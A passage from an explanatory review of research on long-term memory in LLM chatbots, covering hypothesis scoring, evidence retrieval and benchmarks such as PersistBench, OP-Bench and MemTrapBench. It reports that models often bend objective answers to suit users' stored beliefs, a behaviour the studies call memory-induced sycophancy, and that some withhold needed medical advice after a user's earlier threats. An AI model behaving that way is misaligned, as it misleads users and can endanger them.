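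surprise = reliability × (½ × difference in meaning + ½ × contradiction)

The system measures the difference in meaning with embeddings and estimates the contradiction with a small separate model. Reliability is low when the search gives many memories similar scores, because no memory then clearly matches the message. If the surprise is 0.2 or less, the system strengthens the memories that the message supports. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it writes a new hypothesis. Above 0.6, it stores the new observation as a fact with a score of 0.85 and lowers the scores of the memories that the message contradicts. This last step addresses a weakness seen in MirageBench's pilot study, where no model withdrew an inference after the user contradicted it.

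When a message supports a memory, the score rises as follows:

new score = old score + strength × (1 − old score)

A model rates the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1. Suppose "avoids social events" starts at 0.55 after the March dinner, and the model gives each later cancellation a strength of 0.4. The score rises to 0.73 in April and 0.84 in May, so the trait becomes a fact. If the model accounts for the strike and the deadline and rates the strength near 0, the trait remains a hypothesis. The scores delay a hasty conclusion, but the model still has to judge whether each event supports the trait.

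Latent inferences also fade quickly. One that starts at 0.55 falls below 0.1 after eight exchanges in a row without support, and the system then deletes it. A guess from March would almost certainly be gone before the April dinner. This would prevent the error without the system identifying why the user cancelled, but the same rule would also delete a true trait that appeared only once a month.

### What the tests of PreCoMem isolate

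Zhong and colleagues removed the stage that holds ambiguous evidence as hypotheses to test its value. Without it, the system treated ambiguous evidence as a contradiction on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and stored it directly as an established belief on the other three tests.

| Test | With hypotheses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| LongMemEval | 84.3% | 81.2% |
| AMemGym (a simulated user whose situation changes) | 45.8% | 44.4% |
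| LoCoMo-Plus | 22.4% | 18.9% |
| DiMoBench (their own test of gradual changes in attitude) | 84% | 72% |

The stage helped in every test, though by far the largest gain was on the test that the researchers had built themselves.

None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of scoring guesses lower than events. To measure it, the researchers would need to keep the hypotheses but start them at the same score as events. The effect may be small, because the typical starting scores differ by only about 0.1 and a single supporting message can add more than that. Explicit events can also be exempt from fading, which probably matters more. The distinction works only if the model recognises its guesses as guesses, and MirageBench's self-audits suggest that models often don't.

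The tests also score answers to questions, and a system can answer well while holding unsupported traits. The precision of promoted hypotheses is a more direct measure. In the ten LoCoMo conversations, the system created an average of 123 hypotheses per conversation and promoted 43. Zhong and colleagues report a precision of 0.78 for these promotions, which implies that about nine of the 43 were mistakes.

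DiMoBench includes a case similar to the dinner example, but the conclusion it scores as correct would be wrong there. Mike, an invented user who used to enjoy parties, starts turning down invitations. One question is whether he is really busy or making excuses. The expected answer is that he is busy, but that work would not have stopped him before. To answer a later question correctly, the system must know that he no longer likes lively places. This is correct for Mike because the designers decided in advance that the attitudes of all five users would change. No user in the test refuses invitations only because of work, so a system that inferred a trait from every series of refusals could do well on these questions.

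PreCoMem also seems to do little about memories that go unused. It scored 22.4% on LoCoMo-Plus, barely above the 21.1% that GPT-4o scored by rereading the whole conversation.

### Gathering enough evidence for a question

A system that has kept the original conversations may still fail to bring together the facts a question needs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, built QEMem to do this at the moment of answering. It works in four steps:

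1. A model plans the search. It decides what kind of answer the question needs and whether it must combine several memories or work out dates, then writes extra search queries.
2. The system runs every query against summaries of past episodes, extracted facts and the original messages, using both embeddings and BM25.
3. A model turns the results into notes. Each has a claim, its role in answering the question, references to its sources, a word-for-word quotation and, where it matters, a date. A program checks that the quotation appears in the source, and flags it if not.
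4. The model judges whether the notes are sufficient. If not, it describes what is missing and writes new queries, and the system searches again.

To combine the result lists in the second step, the program gives each entry a score:

score = sum of 1 / (k + rank) over all lists in which the entry appears

If the constant k is 60, an entry that ranks first in one list scores 1/61, or 0.016, while an entry that ranks fifth in each of two lists scores 2/65, or 0.031. An entry that several searches find therefore beats one that only one search ranks highly.

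Suppose the birthday planner asks why they missed the April dinner. The first search might return only the summary "cancelled three dinners this spring". Because the summary gives no reason, the model could then search the original messages for the April dinner, where it would find the train strike.

On 1,540 LoCoMo questions, QEMem scored 91.43% with Claude Opus 4.5, 7.6 points above the best competing system, MemR³, at 83.83%. QEMem used the memory store of another system, NEMORI, which scored 80.71% with its own search. Because QEMem and NEMORI had the same stored memories, the 10.7-point gap between them is a better measure of how much a change in search and use can improve scores.

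QEMem and NEMORI were about equally accurate on the 68.8% of questions for which NEMORI's search found the episodes containing every supporting message. The other 31.2%, for which NEMORI missed some of the evidence, accounted for 98% of QEMem's net gain. At least on LoCoMo, a strong model mostly uses the evidence it is given, as Yuan and colleagues also found.

### Which steps of QEMem help

Li, Yang and colleagues added the steps one at a time. They compared the results with a plain search that gave the model the same amount of text as the full method:

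| Version | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Planned search at three levels of detail | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| With notes tied to sources | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| With a check for missing evidence | 91.4% | 89.6% |

The planned search produced most of the improvement. On its own, it cost less than half as much per question as the full method and, for Opus, slightly less than the plain search. The notes made almost no difference to accuracy.

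The check for missing evidence helped when it led to another search. With Opus, this happened for 131 questions, and accuracy on them rose from 61.8% to 71.0%. But when some of the supporting messages were missing from its context, the model asked for another search only 21.1% of the time. It may have had enough to answer in some of the other cases, but a model evidently can't be relied on to detect missing evidence.

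An accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim beside it. With Opus, 97.7% of quotations matched their sources, ignoring minor differences in formatting. But an LLM judge that checked a sample of 144 notes against their sources found only about 67% of the claims fully supported (95% interval 57% to 77%). Very few of the other claims were simply wrong. Most got the main fact right but added an unsupported detail, such as a date or the speaker's name. The pointers in Park and colleagues' design don't guarantee that a claim is supported either.

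### What QEMem cannot recover

QEMem leaves the write step unchanged, so it can find only what another system has stored. NEMORI suits it well because it keeps nearly all of the original messages. If the store held only "user cancelled three dinners this spring", the model might detect that the reasons were missing, but no search could recover them. At most, the model could report the gap or request the reasons from the user. The LoCoMo result therefore shows only how well a system can recover evidence that is stored but hard to find.

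QEMem could also make an unsupported trait look more trustworthy. If the store contains "user avoids social events", a note can quote that entry exactly and pass the quotation check even if the original conversations don't support the entry. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that quotations often come from summaries of episodes, and that matching them doesn't show whether the summaries are faithful. They did not test for this error or test whether a model acts on a memory when the request doesn't mention it.

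### When using a memory is the mistake

Better evidence and better search make a chatbot more likely to use what it has stored. Several tests cover cases in which it should not use a memory, even an accurate one.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models a list of facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question. The 500 cases cover three situations:

- In 200 cases, memories about one subject have no bearing on a question about another. The model fails if they distort its answer, which the researchers call cross-domain leakage. Mentioning a user's divorce in a reply about tax software would probably count. Using a memory from another subject is allowed where it is relevant.
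- In 200 cases, the question calls for an objective answer and the memories include the user's beliefs or identity. The model fails if it bends the answer to suit them, as it might by telling a homeopath that homeopathy cures flu. The researchers call this memory-induced sycophancy, meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
- In 100 cases, a good answer needs at least one of the memories. The model fails if it uses none of the relevant ones or only some of them.

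The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. To find difficult cases, the researchers had a model generate combinations of memories and questions, and a search program kept varying those that made three test models fail most clearly. The researchers then kept the cases that also made three further models fail, and people checked every one for realism. Because of this selection, the rates show that nearly all current models are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

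A model's ability to use helpful memories was only weakly related to its ability to avoid leakage and sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of both failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories best. A model's utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences it acts on, therefore does little to predict whether it will ignore a preference when it should.

### Dividing memories by subject

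Many chatbots give the model its memories as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether sorting the same memories under headings would reduce leakage. Their simplest version has eleven fixed subjects, including health, employment, finance and romantic life. A more flexible version lets the sorting model add subjects, such as family. The model that answers still receives every memory.

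They ran seven models on PersistBench. With a plain list, the average failure rate was 56.2% for leakage and 23.3% for helpful memories.

| Change to the list | Leakage failures | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven fixed subjects | 5.7 points lower | 24.4% |
| Fixed subjects plus new ones | 8.8 points lower | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar enough to the question | 31.8 points lower | 71.3% |

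The flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by as much as 14 points for DeepSeek V3.2, a useful gain for such a simple change. The models also used helpful memories slightly more often, so the gain did not come from ignoring memory altogether. But close to half of the leakage cases still failed. A version with two levels of headings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points.

A leakage score can be misleading on its own, as the bottom row of the table shows. Dropping every memory below a similarity of 0.50 prevented far more leakage than the headings did, but the model then failed to use helpful memories in 71% of cases. In the birthday party example, this filter could easily drop Ines's allergy, because "Ines has a peanut allergy" isn't very similar to "help me plan a party".

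Headings barely reduced sycophancy, which had a failure rate of 96.5% with the plain list and about 95% with the new layouts. This makes sense, because a memory of what the user believes about a subject belongs under the same heading as a question about that subject. Hannoon and colleagues also found that the method fails when a memory belongs to more than one subject. For example, Ines's allergy concerns both health and social life, and a model that found it under "health" might not connect it with a party.

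PersistBench treats every memory as correct and supplies it directly, so these results do not cover unsupported traits or lost evidence. A false trait would appear under a suitable heading, just as a true one would.

### The trade-off in OP-Bench

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests complete memory systems, including their search. It distinguishes three kinds of over-personalisation: bringing up irrelevant memories, deferring too much to the user, and giving nearly the same reply to different questions. Its 1,700 test cases come from the conversations of 20 LoCoMo speakers. Each kind counts for a third of the score, and a higher score means less over-personalisation.

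Across six models, adding memory lowered the score by between 26.2% and 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. The researchers also measured how well each system answered LoCoMo questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Memory | OP-Bench score | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | not tested |
| Simple retrieval | 56.0 | 48.7% |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1% |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8% |
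| MemOS | 41.9 | 77.9% |

Mem0's 6.1% on LoCoMo is probably due to a fault in the set-up, since Zhong and colleagues measured 58% for Mem0 with the same model. Of the other three systems, the two that answered more questions correctly also over-personalised more. Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise more severely, though a handful of systems is weak evidence for a general rule.

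The comparison with no memory exaggerates the harm in one respect, because a model that knows nothing about the user cannot bring up an irrelevant memory and so scores almost 100 on that part of the test. OP-Bench has few cases where a memory could improve the score, so the researchers paired it with LoCoMo.

They trace much of the problem to search. The systems returned memories even when nothing in the store was related to the question, and the models then gave each word of a memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much a model draws on each word, and it is only a rough guide to what influenced the answer. Some questions were designed to sound related to a user's interests without being about them. The memories MemU retrieved for these were, on average, around 80% similar to the question, so no similarity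 filter could have removed them without also removing useful ones.

Hu and colleagues then tried several repairs that act after the search, including reordering, filtering and compressing the retrieved memories. These only partly reduced over-personalisation, and often made the systems worse at using memories when personalisation was wanted. Even the best combinations scored well below the systems without memory. As with the similarity filter, much of the apparent improvement came from using memory less.

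### Accurate memories that mislead

*MemTrapBench* tests whether a memory that was right in its original setting can spoil a model's work on a new task. (*The Compliance Trap* (2026) introduces a different benchmark with the same name, for agents that browse the web.) Besides the 350 problems in which a familiar strategy no longer works, it has three other kinds of case:

- In 350 cases, the user moves on to a new task and the rules of the old one no longer apply. For example, the history requires a strict XML format for a production system, and the user then wants a single voltage reading as a plain number for a quick local check.
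- In 150 cases, the user has attacked the assistant for an answer that was wrong only in special circumstances. A child with a rare condition could not have epinephrine, and the question now concerns a healthy child in anaphylactic shock, who needs it.
- In 200 cases, the history sets up a false rule, often for a simulation or a game, and the user later asks about the real world.

The last group deliberately uses false premises, so the benchmark's overall score doesn't measure the effect of accurate memories alone. The table therefore also gives an average for the other three groups, calculated from the published scores. "Full history" means the model read the whole conversation, and the other four are memory systems.

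| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash: all cases | Gemini 3 Flash: accurate memories | Qwen3-30B: all cases | Qwen3-30B: accurate memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 78.7 |
| Full history | 60.7 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| LightMem | 70.1 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| MemOS | 60.7 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| SimpleMem | 54.7 | 53.6 | 62.9 | 64.8 |
| EverMemOS | 71.2 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 69.4 |

All five ways of providing memory scored lower than providing none, with or without the false premises. The exact figures may be unreliable, because three of the scores behind the table are the same for both models to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The scores also combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so a correct answer reached inefficiently loses points.

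A control experiment makes it unlikely that the length of the history caused the low scores. On one set of cases about changed tasks, Gemini scored 92.3 without memory and 94.4 with a history that contained no misleading rule. When the history included the rule, the score fell to 31.1.

The epinephrine cases are less clear evidence of a mistaken generalisation. The instructions for writing them specify that the user forbids the correct answer with threats and the assistant swears never to give it again. A model that later withholds epinephrine is making a dangerous mistake, but it is also following an order that nobody has withdrawn.

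Like OP-Bench, this benchmark can show harm from memory but not benefit because, unlike the question about Ines, none of its questions requires memory. It establishes that an accurate, relevant memory can do harm, but it can't establish that a chatbot would be better off without memory.

### A prompt that warns about memory

*MemTrapBench* also proposes a repair, AdaptiveMem, which is an addition to the system prompt. It warns the model that earlier context can hurt an answer as well as help, and describes four risks to watch for. It tells the model to work out the task from the latest message alone, keep only clearly relevant context, and put facts and safety first if a memory conflicts with the request.

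They tested it with three of the memory set-ups on 200 random cases from their own benchmark and 200 from LongMemEval. The table gives the gains on their benchmark in percentage points:

| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| LightMem | 14.9 | 2.5 |
| EverMemOS | 11.3 | 2.6 |

These gains are large for Gemini. If the 200 cases are typical, LightMem with the prompt would score about as well as no memory. The gains for Qwen are small enough that chance could explain some of them. They may be small because a weaker model follows such general advice less well. On LongMemEval, the prompt raised four of the six scores by up to four points and left the other two unchanged, so it did no visible harm to ordinary recall.

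The trial's main weakness is that its prompt lists the benchmark's own four categories of risk, under the same names. A model that has just read a description of a mistake is more likely to avoid it, so the gain might be smaller for mistakes the prompt doesn't describe. *MemAdapter* (2026), which presents a later method, also reports higher MemTrapBench scores with all five memory systems it tested. The largest gains were in cases where the task had changed.

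It is still unknown how AdaptiveMem affects a model's use of memories that it should apply without being asked. LongMemEval doesn't test this, because its questions are directly about the past. If a user requests a party menu, a model that works out the task from the latest message alone might treat an allergy mentioned in another chat as irrelevant and suggest satay. Feng and colleagues' paired questions could test for this. A fall in the utilisation rate after adding the prompt would mean that the model had avoided one failure but was now leaving relevant memories unused.
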